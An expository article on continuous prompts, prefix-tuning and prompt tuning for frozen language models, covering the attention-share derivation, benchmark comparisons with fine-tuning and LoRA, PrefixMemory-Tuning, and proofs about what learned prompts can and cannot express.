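# Continuous prompts and prefixes: how hard they are to learn and how reliably they control a language model

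## What continuous prompts are, and what reliable control would mean

A continuous prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that sits in front of a language model's input, or inside the model's layers, and changes what the model writes. Training adjusts these vectors while the model's own weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learned in its original training, stay frozen. Three research groups published versions of the idea in early 2021, called prefix-tuning, prompt tuning and P-tuning. Researchers still build on it. For example, *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that trains only a pool of such vectors and keeps the model frozen.

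Much of the appeal of continuous prompts was that they made it easier to store and serve a model adapted to many tasks. Fine-tuning, the older way of adapting a model, updates either all of the weights or a small added set, as in LoRA. Full fine-tuning produces a complete copy of the model for every task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put one copy of an 11-billion-weight model at 42 GiB. A short continuous prompt for the same model takes up about 80 kilobytes. With such prompts, many tasks can share one model, and a server can handle requests for different tasks in a single batch by putting a different prompt in front of each.

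### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. It stores a vector, called an embedding, for each entry, and its first step is to replace each input token with its embedding. In the largest version of T5, a family of models from Google, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a twelve-token sentence becomes a grid of 12 rows and 4,096 columns. After this step, the model works only with numbers.

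The grid passes through a stack of layers. Each layer returns a grid of the same shape, in which every row has absorbed some information from other rows through attention. At each position, the layer takes a weighted average of vectors called values, one from every position it may draw on. It sets the weights by comparing the current position with another set of vectors called keys. After the last layer, the model uses the final row to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole string.

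A frozen model's output depends on its context, so anyone who can change the context can change the output. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) starts with a one-word example, in which putting "Barack" in front sharply raises the probability of "Obama".

Suppose a shop wants to label customer reviews as positive or negative. Given only "The kettle leaked on the second day", a model trained to continue text will probably add another complaint. The shop could add the question "Is this review positive or negative?" next to the review. This is a discrete prompt, which is ordinary text made of tokens from the model's vocabulary. Discrete prompts were a weak tool in 2021. When Li and Liang tried plain instructions for summarising text and describing tables, GPT-2 and BART failed, and only the much larger GPT-3 succeeded. A current chat model would label the kettle review correctly on request,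 so the shop no longer needs a more sophisticated method for a task this easy. The task is still a good test case because the right answer is obvious.

Small changes in a prompt's wording could also change a model's accuracy in ways that were hard to predict from the prompt's meaning. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used fill-in-the-blank sentences to test the model BERT on which country a place is in. When the sentence asked "in which country?" before the blank, BERT's top guess was right 31.4% of the time. Adding "In" before the blank raised this to 51.1%, while asking for the "country or state" without the added "In" gave 19.8%.

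### From a written instruction to a soft prompt

The only way to improve a text prompt is to swap one token for another. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10²² five-token prompts, and it has nothing halfway between "review" and "opinion". Gradient descent trains neural networks through many tiny adjustments, so it can't work on the tokens themselves. But the embedding step turns each token into a list of numbers, which can change by any amount.

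A soft prompt takes advantage of this. It consists of m trainable vectors, each as long as a word embedding, placed where the embeddings of a written prompt would go. If E(x) is the embeddings of the review x and P is the added vectors, the model receives P followed by E(x). Lester and colleagues named the training of P "prompt tuning".

Training needs example reviews with known labels. For each one, the program runs the frozen model on P and the review, and reads off the probability of the desired output, say the word "negative". Backpropagation then shows how a small change to each number in P would alter the logarithm of that probability, and the program nudges P in the direction that raises it. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 such steps with 32 examples in each. In symbols, the goal is

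$$\max_{P} \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_{\phi}(y \mid P, x)$$

where φ stands for the frozen weights, y for the desired output, and the sum runs over the training examples. If y has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of theirs, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Full fine-tuning maximises the same sum. The difference is in which numbers may move: φ in fine-tuning, P here.

If "negative" has probability 0.2 after the kettle review, that example contributes log 0.2, about −1.61, to the sum. At 0.9 it contributes about −0.11, and at 0.99 about −0.01. Examples the model still gets badly wrong have the most room to improve, so they have the most influence on the vectors. The sum includes only reviews in the training set, and nothing in it favors vectors a person could understand.

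The prompts are small compared with the model. Each vector for the largest T5 has 4,096 trainable numbers, so a five-vector prompt has 20,480. Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors in their main experiments, or 409,600 numbers, which is less than 0.004% of the model's parameters.

### Prefixes and P-tuning

A soft prompt enters at the model's input, and the frozen layers above convert it into keys and values that the review's tokens can attend to. A prefix needs no conversion because its trainable vectors are themselves keys and values, with a separate set for each layer. Training these vectors is called prefix-tuning. Li and Liang first considered training only word embeddings, as in a soft prompt, but judged that too restrictive and extended the trainable part to all layers.

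A prefix needs more numbers per position than a soft prompt. GPT-2 Medium, for example, has 24 layers, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each. A prefix of length five for this model needs 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 numbers, which fits the roughly 250,000 that Li and Liang give. A soft prompt of the same length would need 5,120, or one forty-eighth as many. Both are small beside the model's 345 million weights.

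Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) describe in *ReasonCACHE* how written prompts, soft prompts and prefixes nest. Once a written or soft prompt has gone through the frozen model, it amounts to a set of keys and values at every layer. A prefix can copy that set exactly, or use keys and values that no input could produce. The nesting is exact for models that process text strictly from left to right. But in T5, every position in the encoder, the half that processes the input, can draw on every other, so the input can change how the soft prompt is processed at each layer. A fixed prefix cannot reproduce that, and Lester and colleagues count this adaptation to the input as an advantage of their soft-prompt method.

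P-tuning, from Liu and colleagues, also puts the vectors at the input layer, but they can go anywhere among the words. For example, a prompt for the capital of Britain might consist of three trainable vectors, the word "Britain", three more vectors, and then the blank. For the shop's task, vectors could go on both sides of the review, with a real token such as a question mark between them as an anchor. A small neural network generates the vectors during training, and the user discards the network afterwards.

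The early P-tuning results come from two different setups. When Liu and colleagues tested factual recall, they kept the model frozen, and accuracy on one 11-billion-weight model rose from 23.1% with hand-written prompts to 64.2% with P-tuning. In their experiments on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, they trained the vectors and the model's weights together, so those scores are not evidence of how well the vectors steer a frozen model. Li, Su and Collier (2025), in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, list P-tuning as a method that freezes the model, which is not true of the 2021 SuperGLUE runs.

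### The result that made the case

In its first tests, prefix-tuning performed about as well as full fine-tuning. Li and Liang trained GPT-2 Medium to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. The prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written reference texts, and fine-tuning scored 68.2. On news summaries with the model BART, the prefix did slightly worse, scoring 36.05 on ROUGE-L, a similar overlap measure, compared with 37.25 for fine-tuning, even with a prefix 2% of the model's size.

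The more striking finding came from prompt tuning, which linked success to the size of the model. SuperGLUE has eight tasks in English, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given a written prompt with a few worked examples, GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, scored 71.8 on it, while the largest T5 scored 89.3 after fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt for each task on five sizes of T5 and compared the results with fine-tuning. *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) gives the scores as averages over three runs.

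| T5 size | Weights | Prompt tuning | Fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 59.8 | 62.8 | 3.0 |
| Base | 220 million | 63.1 | 73.7 | 10.6 |
| Large | 770 million | 74.5 | 81.3 | 6.8 |
| XL | 3 billion | 79.2 | 83.1 | 3.9 |
| XXL | 11 billion | 88.8 | 89.9 | 1.1 |

The gap is widest at Base and narrows as the models get larger. At the smallest size it is modest, mainly because fine-tuning does poorly too. Readers may disagree about whether the 1.1-point gap at XXL counts as parity, since runs of either method at that size typically differed by only 0.2. But five XXL prompts that Lester and colleagues trained for a different experiment averaged 90.5, above the fine-tuning figure in the table. "Matched at 11 billion" is a fair summary, but only of an average over eight tasks on one family of models.

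Some of the shortfall on smaller models came from stopping training early. At the Base size, Vu and colleagues raised prompt tuning's score from 63.1 to 66.6 by training for 262,144 steps instead of 30,000. The frozen model had also been trained further. T5 was originally trained to fill in gaps in damaged text, so Lester and colleagues trained it for 100,000 more steps on ordinary text continuation before freezing it. Without this extra training, the mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid label on many tasks. They copied part of the input or produced nothing, and so scored zero on those tasks. For example, a shop using such a model to label a product review might get "leaked on the second day" instead of "negative".

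Results on later models are mixed. Gupta and colleagues found that prefixes worked well on reasoning tasks and soft prompts worked poorly, while *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) reports that soft prompts did better than prefixes.

### Six questions inside "reliable control"

Suppose the shop trains its prompt, tests it on reviews not used in training, and finds that 95% of the labels are correct. Whether the shop now controls the model depends on which of six questions it cares about, and a good answer to one is little evidence of a good answer to the others.

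The most basic question is whether any setting of the vectors would make this frozen model label reviews well. If none would, more training won't help. The method's expressive power is the set of behaviours that some setting could produce. Review labelling very likely falls within it, since the models' original training data contains so many reviews, but other behaviours may not. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts steered pretrained predictors very effectively but still had a limit. For example, no soft prompt could optimally adapt a predictor that had learned to forecast tosses of coins with every possible bias to a world with only two kinds of coin.

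Training may miss a good setting of the vectors even when one exists. *Delta Tuning* (2022), a broad comparison of parameter-efficient adaptation methods, found that soft prompts converge much more slowly than full fine-tuning and the other methods it tested. Li and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the learning rate and the vectors' starting values. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that no setting of the vectors could do the task.

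If the shop retrains its prompt next year on the same reviews with a new seed, it may get a different labeller. The seed is the random number that fixes the starting values and the order of the data. In the three-run averages above, the standard deviation for prompt tuning at the Large size was 2.2 points, against 0.6 for fine-tuning. If the shop trains only once, it cannot know whether it got a good run or a bad one. Two runs with equal scores can also disagree about which reviews are negative, and the standard deviation of the scores does not measure this disagreement.

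A person can check a written prompt such as "Is this review positive or negative?" for mistakes before using it, but can't proofread a continuous prompt made of 20,480 numbers. One approach is to find the vocabulary word whose embedding is nearest to each vector, which *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) treats as a rough diagnostic at best. That study trains continuous prompts to shift a model's judgments on logic puzzles, and describes each prompt by its effects on the answers. This method is workable, but it covers only the inputs that someone tested.

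A prompt may also fail when later inputs differ from its training inputs, which researchers call domain shift. For example, a prompt trained on kettle reviews may misread film reviews, where "unpredictable" is praise. Agreement between runs doesn't rule this out, because ten prompts trained on kettle reviews can all make the same mistake about film reviews.

Finally, the shop can't be certain that the vectors will produce the right label for the next review. Training raises the probability of the right label on the examples it used, and a high score on held-back reviews only estimates performance on similar reviews. The model's final step also gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so in principle no setting of the vectors can rule out a wrong label or an output that isn't a label. The shop can write a program that compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative"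 and reports the more probable label. The program guarantees that the result is one of the two labels, but the vectors still determine which one, and they can be wrong.

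## How a prefix acts on a frozen model's attention

A prefix affects a frozen model only through the weighted averages that attention computes in each layer. Writing out these averages shows which effects a prefix has directly and why the length of the text matters.

### One attention head

Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own frozen weights. Take a single head that is working at the last word of "The kettle leaked". It represents the current position by a vector called the query. To compare the query with a key, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, divides by the square root of d (the number of entries) and takes the exponential. The result is a similarity, which is always positive. If q is the query and the input has n keys k and n values v, the similarities s and the head's output o are

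$$s_j = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j}$$

Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials, which gives weights that add up to 1. If the exponentials for "The", "kettle" and "leaked" are 1, 4 and 5, the total is 10 and the weights are 10%, 40% and 50%.

### Adding the prefix

A prefix of p vectors adds p keys and p values to the head's lists. Within this layer, the query, the input's similarities and the input's values all stay as they were. Let r stand for the query's similarities to the prefix keys and u for the prefix values. The new output is

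$$o' = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j v_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p} r_i u_i}{S + R}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \quad R = \sum_{i=1}^{p} r_i$$

Multiplying and dividing the input part by S, and the prefix part by R, separates the two:

$$o' = \frac{S}{S+R}\cdot\frac{\sum_j s_j v_j}{S} + \frac{R}{S+R}\cdot\frac{\sum_i r_i u_i}{R}$$

The second factor in the first term is the old output o. The second factor in the second term is a weighted average of the prefix values, which we can call b. So

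$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,b, \qquad \alpha = \frac{R}{R+S}$$

Here α is the prefix share, the fraction of the head's total weight that falls on the prefix. If we add a one-vector prefix with a similarity of 10 to the kettle sentence, α is 10/20, and the new output lies halfway between the old output and the prefix value.

He, Ma and colleagues (2021) published this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, with the totals for both prefix and input in the denominator. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives α with only the prefix terms in the denominator. That α would always equal 1, so any prefix would erase the input from every head. This must be a slip, because the paper's full attention formula includes both totals.

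The result also covers soft prompts in models that process text from left to right, because the frozen layers of these models turn a soft prompt into the equivalent of a prefix.

### How the length of the text changes the prefix share

If every key, from the prefix or the input, has the same similarity to the query, α is p/(p + n). With 100 input tokens, ten prefix vectors get 10/110 of the weight, or about 9%. With 10,000 input tokens, they get 10/10,010, or about 0.1%.

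Training can make up for this by raising the similarities of the prefix keys. To get 9% of the attention weight in a text of 10,000 tokens, each of the ten keys needs 100 times the similarity of an average input key. Similarity is the exponential of the score, so this means adding only about 4.6 to the score. But the same keys would then get 91% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens. If the shop trains a prefix on two-line reviews, it may have much less effect on a review of several pages, although the queries also vary with the text and could offset some of the difference.

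Experiments on long outputs fit the formula. *LaPA²* (2025) tested three ways of steering a model with a prefix and found that as the text grew longer, attention on the prefix fell roughly in inverse proportion to its length, and control weakened too. In sentiment tests, the second half of the output matched the requested sentiment 91.83% of the time when the model wrote 256 tokens and 74.93% when it wrote 512. The first half dropped only from 94.33% to 92.47%. Those tests used ordinary text as prefixes, but accuracy also fell with length in topic-control tests, which used trained vectors. Attention and control declined together, but this does not prove that the drop in attention caused the loss of control.

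At the other extreme, a prefix can take nearly all of the weight and still work well. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) trained prefixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to label abusive online comments. A 500-vector prefix took between 52% and 94% of the attention before the model began its answer, and 90% to 95% while it wrote. Prefixes still gave the best results of the three methods compared. With 1,000 training examples, prefixes averaged 0.812 on a score where 1 is perfect, soft prompts 0.802 and an automatically improved written instruction 0.660. The unadapted model scored 0.609. The input's information can pass upwards even when α is large, because each layer adds its attention output to the vector that was already at that position.

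The prefix share is also a poor measure of how much a model uses a prefix. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) describes a prefix whose vectors started out identical and stayed identical throughout training. Attention on it rose from 19.1% with 2 vectors to 29.6% with 32, but accuracy stayed at about 64%. More copies of the same key increase R but give the head no new information. Blocking attention to the prefix and measuring how much performance drops is a better test. When Aleksandrov and colleagues did this, their model fell back to its unadapted performance, so it depended on the prefix.

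The same team found that a prefix can make a model worse at predicting text outside the task. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On encyclopedia text, the 48-layer model Qwen3-30B-A3B had a perplexity of 6.97. An untrained 500-vector prefix raised it to 48, and one of the trained prefixes raised it to 275. Removing that trained prefix from the first six layers brought the perplexity back to about 9, and the model kept most of its gain on the labelling task. But a second prefix, trained with a smaller learning rate, lost most or all of its gain when they removed it from the same layers.

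### What a prefix cannot change within a layer

Adding the prefix changes each input token's weight from s/S to s/(S + R), which multiplies every input token's old weight by the same factor, 1 − α. In the kettle example, the weights on "The", "kettle" and "leaked" fall from 10%, 40% and 50% to 5%, 20% and 25%. "Leaked" still gets 1.25 times as much weight as "kettle", and no prefix can change that ratio in this layer. Fine-tuning can, because it alters the matrices that produce the queries and keys and so changes each similarity separately.

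Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) focus on this point in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, which first appeared in 2023. They add that the prefix only biases the head's output towards a vector b. With one prefix vector, b is fixed, and the input affects only how far the output moves towards it. With p prefix vectors, b is a mixture of p fixed vectors in proportions set by the query. A longer prefix should therefore allow more varied changes to the output.

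In practice, the extra vectors may add little. When Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 to classify emotions, the first layer divided its attention among the ten vectors in almost the same way for every input, so b was nearly constant. In the third layer, the weights on three of the vectors varied widely. They suggest that training puts competing demands on each vector, because its key has to attract attention while its value has to supply a useful direction. That explanation fits their method, where frozen matrices derive the key and the value from one trainable vector. It fits less well when the key and value are separate trainable vectors, as in the original prefix-tuning.

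The result depends on some assumptions:

- The vectors that enter the layer must be the same with and without the prefix. This is certain only in the first layer, because a prefix there changes what all later layers receive.
- The keys and values of the prefix must not depend on the input. A soft prompt placed after the input breaks this condition, because the frozen layers mix the input into it.
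- The claim about bias covers only the output of attention. Each layer then passes that output through a further, nonlinear network, which can turn the same shift into different changes for different inputs.

The result is exact when the assumptions hold. Petrov and colleagues checked it on a head in the first layer of Meta's LLaMA. After they rescaled the attention weights on the input tokens to add up to 1, the attention pattern was the same with and without a prefix.

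They also built a case in which the limit makes a prefix fail completely. They trained a one-layer, one-head model to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time, then tried to adapt it to descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85%, but a one-vector prefix scored 0% across ten random seeds. The trained head gave most weight to the smallest digits first, while the new task required the largest first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

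### What changes in deeper layers

With a second layer, the prefix can change attention patterns after all. Petrov and colleagues derive this too, for a simplified model in which the output of one attention layer goes straight into the next. With a one-vector prefix in the first layer, position i sends on (1 − α) times its old output plus α times the fixed vector b. Before the softmax, the second layer scores a pair of positions by multiplying their two vectors through a frozen matrix H. Expanding that product gives

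$$o_i'^{\top} H o_j' = \alpha_i\alpha_j\, b^{\top}Hb + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\, o_i^{\top}Hb + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\, b^{\top}Ho_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\, o_i^{\top}Ho_j$$

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third term contains b and the vector at position j, so it differs between input tokens. It can raise the score of "leaked" and lower the score of "kettle", so the ratio that was fixed in the first layer can change in the second.

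A prefix can still do less than fine-tuning. Apart from the scaling factors, each new term involves the content of only one of the two positions. Fine-tuning can change H, and so change how the content of two positions combines. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes remain less expressive than fine-tuning in deep models, but most of their experiments used small models on toy problems, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models. Separate theorems address which tasks these limits rule out.

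The word "bias" can also mislead in a deep model, because it suggests that the prefix has the same effect on every input. Aleksandrov and colleagues tested this on Gemma by averaging, over many comments, the change that the prefix made to the model's internal vectors. When they removed the prefix and added this average at every token the model wrote, they recovered about 9% of the prefix's gain. A trained linear map that computed a separate correction for each input from the model's own vector recovered 79%, so most of the effect depended on the comment.

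### The PrefixMemory-Tuning diagnosis

Wang and colleagues observe that prefix-tuning has fallen out of use on modern models, where LoRA does better. The common explanation, which they attribute to Petrov, Torr and Bibi, is that a prefix cannot alter attention patterns. Wang and colleagues argue that this holds only for shallow models. As evidence, they plotted the last-layer attention weights of LLaMA2-7B-Chat before and after prefix-tuning, leaving out the weight on the prefix and rescaling the rest. The pattern over the input tokens had clearly changed.

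The plots are thin evidence because they cover only one example from the training task and one from another task, but the two-layer derivation gives good reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also compared the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training, on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. The added term αb would shift the internal vectors even if every attention pattern stayed the same, so this is less direct evidence of changes in attention than the plots, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a close proxy.

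The two papers therefore disagree less about attention patterns than the reply suggests. Petrov and colleagues proved that the pattern is fixed within a layer whose inputs are fixed, and showed how it can change in the next layer. Wang and colleagues showed examples of such a change in real models. The two groups still disagree about why prefixes perform badly.

Wang and colleagues blame the trade-off built into α. Because α grows with the length of the prefix relative to the input, a long prefix leaves the input contributing too little to each head, and a long input leaves the prefix contributing too little. They expect the prefix's contribution to shrink further as models write longer chains of reasoning.

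In their main experiment, they trained each method on one example per class for each task and measured accuracy on the standard test set. They repeated this five times with new examples and averaged the results. The tasks were to label Reddit comments with one of 28 emotions (GoEmotions), sort encyclopedia summaries into 14 types (DBpedia), and answer questions about dates with six options (from the BigBench collection). The prefix had 32 vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

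| Model | Task | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | GoEmotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | DBpedia | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | BigBench | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GoEmotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | DBpedia | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
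| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | BigBench | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

The prefix came last in every row, well behind LoRA. On LLaMA2, its scores on GoEmotions and BigBench were close to the 3.6% and 16.7% that guessing would give.

The cause is less clear. The accuracy tests used only one prefix length, so they do not show whether accuracy rises and falls with α. Poor training could produce the same scores. The paper gives a single small learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, and prefixes are sensitive to this setting. They also often need help such as reparameterisation, the small training-time network that P-tuning also uses. If an untrained prefix disrupts a model as badly as it disrupted Qwen3 in the perplexity test, a prefix that had barely moved from its starting values could by itself bring accuracy close to guessing.

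With more data, prefixes do better on recent models. On the comment-labelling task, training prefixes on 200 examples raised Gemma's score from 0.609 to 0.745. That comparison did not include LoRA, so it does not contradict the ranking in the table, but the gain is evidence against a general claim that prefixes fail on modern models.

### Moving the prefix outside the softmax

The proposed repair removes α from the calculation. Wang and colleagues derive it from the prefix formula in four steps.

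1. They replace α, which varies with the lengths of the prefix and the input, by a fixed mixing proportion. The input part and the prefix part now each have their own softmax, so they no longer compete for weight.
2. They approximate the similarity between a query and a prefix key by a product, φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a simple function that they apply to each vector. Because φ(q) is the same for every prefix vector, it can come out of the sum. What remains inside the sum is a single matrix, built from all the prefix keys and values, which does not depend on the query.
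3. They stop building this matrix from prefix vectors and train a matrix M directly in its place.
4. They drop the denominator of the prefix part, which no longer has a useful role, and let M absorb the mixing proportion.

The result is

$$o' = o + \varphi(q)^{\top} M$$

In the main version, φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and squeezes negative ones to between −1 and 0. The old output now keeps its full weight however strong the added term is, and the added term does not shrink as the text gets longer. The added term still depends on the query, so it differs between positions.

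The repaired method beat LoRA in all six rows of the table, by 8.1 points on average, and beat the ordinary prefix by 29.4. It also beat LoRA in larger accuracy tests. After training on 50,000 examples of critiques of mathematical solutions, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 60.0% with the repaired method and 47.5% with LoRA on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. Those tests did not include an ordinary prefix, so they provide little evidence about whether the trade-off was the original fault.

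The small tests are not conclusive either, because the repair both takes the prefix out of the softmax and replaces a set of vectors with a freely trainable matrix. For LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the new method has 16.9 million trainable numbers, about twice the 8.4 million in a 32-vector prefix (32 layers × 32 vectors × 2 for key and value × 4,096 numbers each). Wang and colleagues also found that the new method's changes to the last layer's attention output spread over many more directions than the prefix's did, which fits the narrow range of b in the GPT-2 experiment. The extra flexibility could account for much of the improvement, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the parts of the design thoroughly.

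An older experiment by He et al. did isolate the first change. They trained a 30-vector prefix to translate English into Romanian, then trained a version in which each head computed o + b instead of (1 − α)o + αb. The BLEU score fell slightly, from 35.2 to 34.9, so removing α did not help on that task, which used short texts and a model from 2020. The trade-off may matter more for long documents and long chains of reasoning, where the formula predicts the smallest prefix share. Testing this would require running the same comparison on those longer texts, with an ordinary prefix and only the softmax changed.

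## What a learned prompt can and cannot make a model do

The expressive power of a prompting method is the set of behaviours that some setting of its vectors could produce. It depends on the model, the kind of prompt and the prompt's length. Training may miss a setting that works, so only a proof can show that none exists. Most existing proofs concern one-layer models, models designed for the proof, or limits far beyond any realistic prompt.

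### The ordering from 2021

Li and Liang argued that prefixes are more expressive than soft prompts, which are more expressive than discrete prompts. In a model that processes text from left to right, such as GPT-2, a soft prompt can do everything a discrete prompt can and more, and a prefix can do everything a soft prompt can and more.

Li and Liang compared the full prefix with vectors trained only at GPT-2's input layer, using the restaurant tables. One input-layer vector gave a BLEU score of 48.1, ten gave 62.2 and twenty gave 61.9. The full prefix scored 69.7. They concluded that training vectors only at the input layer is not expressive enough, and that the score from doing so is an upper bound on what a search over discrete prompts could achieve.

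The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because it compares only the prompts that training found. The prefix may have done better because it can do things that no soft prompt can, or because training finds good prefixes more easily. The upper bound has the same problem. The best possible soft prompt fits the training data at least as well as the best written prompt of the same length, but a soft prompt from one training run may not.

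In another test from the same set, Li and Liang moved the trainable vectors from before the table to between the table and the sentence, where they could no longer affect how GPT-2 processed the table. A single set of keys and values in that position still scored 67.9, which suggests that most of the gain on this task came from steering how GPT-2 wrote the sentence.

*Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, a 2026 paper, found the opposite ranking of soft prompts and prefixes. Each soft prompt or prefix learns from a single mathematics problem. The model attempts the problem eight times, the majority answer counts as correct, and ten steps of reinforcement learning adjust the soft prompt or prefix. Each is then tested on the whole problem set, and the paper reports the best results averaged over three runs. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, soft prompts solved 65% of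 AMC23, a set of American competition problems, and prefixes solved 55%. On the harder AIME24 set, soft prompts solved 20% and prefixes 13.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, soft prompts led by 32.5% to 30% on AMC23 and tied with prefixes at 10% on AIME24.

These test sets are small, with one problem worth 2.5 points on AMC23 and 3.3 on AIME24. But even a large and certain gap could not come from prefixes being less expressive, because both models process text from left to right and a prefix could have copied the winning soft prompt. The prefixes must have done worse because they were harder to train or generalized less well to other problems. They had more than fifty times as many trainable parameters in the Qwen tests, and the researchers trained them with a learning rate ten times as high.

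### Proofs that a suitable prompt exists

Several groups have proved that some transformers (the type of network behind all the models discussed here) can approximate a very wide range of functions when given the right prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), by Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (not the group behind PrefixMemory-Tuning), gives an early version. It covers functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another, with every entry between 0 and 1, and whose output changes by at most L times as much as the input. For any L and any permitted average error, there is one transformer and one prompt length such that, for every function in this class, some prompt of that length makes the transformer approximate the function within that error.

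The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite list of functions, and assigns a prompt to each function. It then constructs a transformer that looks up the function for a given prompt and applies it to the input.

Suppose, for example, that the input and output are single numbers, each rounded to one of ten values. A function is then a list of ten answers, one for each possible input, and there are 10^10 such lists. A prompt of ten numbers can store the list, and the model only has to look up the right entry. If the input and output have four numbers each, there are 10,000 possible inputs with four numbers to store for each, so the prompt needs 40,000 numbers. In general, if the input and output have D numbers each, the prompt needs D × 10^D numbers. A twelve-token review in the largest T5 has 49,152 numbers, so the prompt would need 49,152 × 10^49152.

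Later constructions have also needed enormous prompts. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that a construction by Hu and colleagues needs a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers to store two input–output pairs of two tokens each, with vectors the size of BERT's.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi first showed what a prefix cannot change within one attention layer, and later proved a universality theorem for prefixes. Their model needs only one attention head, and its depth grows in proportion to the length of the input. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) point out in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* that the proof includes no training procedure or experiments, so it does not imply that the prefix can be learned in practice.

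These theorems all let the mathematician choose the model, whereas in practice people have to use a model that someone else trained to predict text. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) instead considers a transformer with random weights. It proves that for any function in a certain smooth class, there almost surely exists a soft prompt that makes the transformer approximate that function. The approximation improves as the prompt gets longer, with a trade-off between the prompt's length, the size of its vectors and the width of the model. The result does not need a specially built model, but it proves only that a suitable prompt exists. It also shows that this kind of expressive power does not depend on pretraining and so cannot explain why prompts work much better on pretrained models.

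### Two reviews that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues also proved a negative result for a model with one layer and one attention head. It concerns two inputs that end in the same token, such as the reviews "broke yesterday" and "arrived yesterday". At "yesterday", the model should produce one particular vector meaning "negative" for the first review and another meaning "positive" for the second.

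Let o₁ and o₂ be the attention outputs at "yesterday" in the two reviews without a prompt. With a prompt they become

$$o_1' = (1-\alpha_1)\,o_1 + \alpha_1 b, \qquad o_2' = (1-\alpha_2)\,o_2 + \alpha_2 b$$

The vector b is the same in both reviews because it depends only on the prompt and the query, and the query comes from the shared word "yesterday". The prefix shares α₁ and α₂ can differ because "broke" and "arrived" receive different amounts of attention.

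After attention, the layer adds the vector for "yesterday" and applies its nonlinear network. If no two inputs to that network give the same output, only one attention output leads to the desired result for each review. Call these targets t₁ and t₂, and suppose the vectors have four entries:

| | Review 1 | Review 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output without a prompt | o₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) | o₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) |
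| Target | t₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | t₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1) |

To hit the first target, the prompt must satisfy

$$\alpha_1 b = t_1 - (1-\alpha_1)\,o_1 = (-(1-\alpha_1),\ 0,\ 1,\ 0)$$

so the third entry of b has to be 1/α₁, which is at least 1. To hit the second target, it must satisfy

$$\alpha_2 b = t_2 - (1-\alpha_2)\,o_2 = (0,\ -(1-\alpha_2),\ 0,\ 1)$$

so the third entry of b has to be 0. No vector meets both conditions. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it can only change b and the two shares, and the contradiction holds for all their values. A prefix fails too, since the argument already lets b be any vector.

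In this example, the prompt fails even if the shop needs only the right label to be more probable, rather than an exact match. Suppose the model answers "negative" when the third entry is larger than the fourth, and "positive" otherwise. The difference between those entries is α₁(b₃ − b₄) in the first review and α₂(b₃ − b₄) in the second. The two differences always have the same sign, so both reviews get the same label. The frozen layer distinguishes the reviews only in the first two entries, and the prompt cannot move that information to the entries that decide the label.

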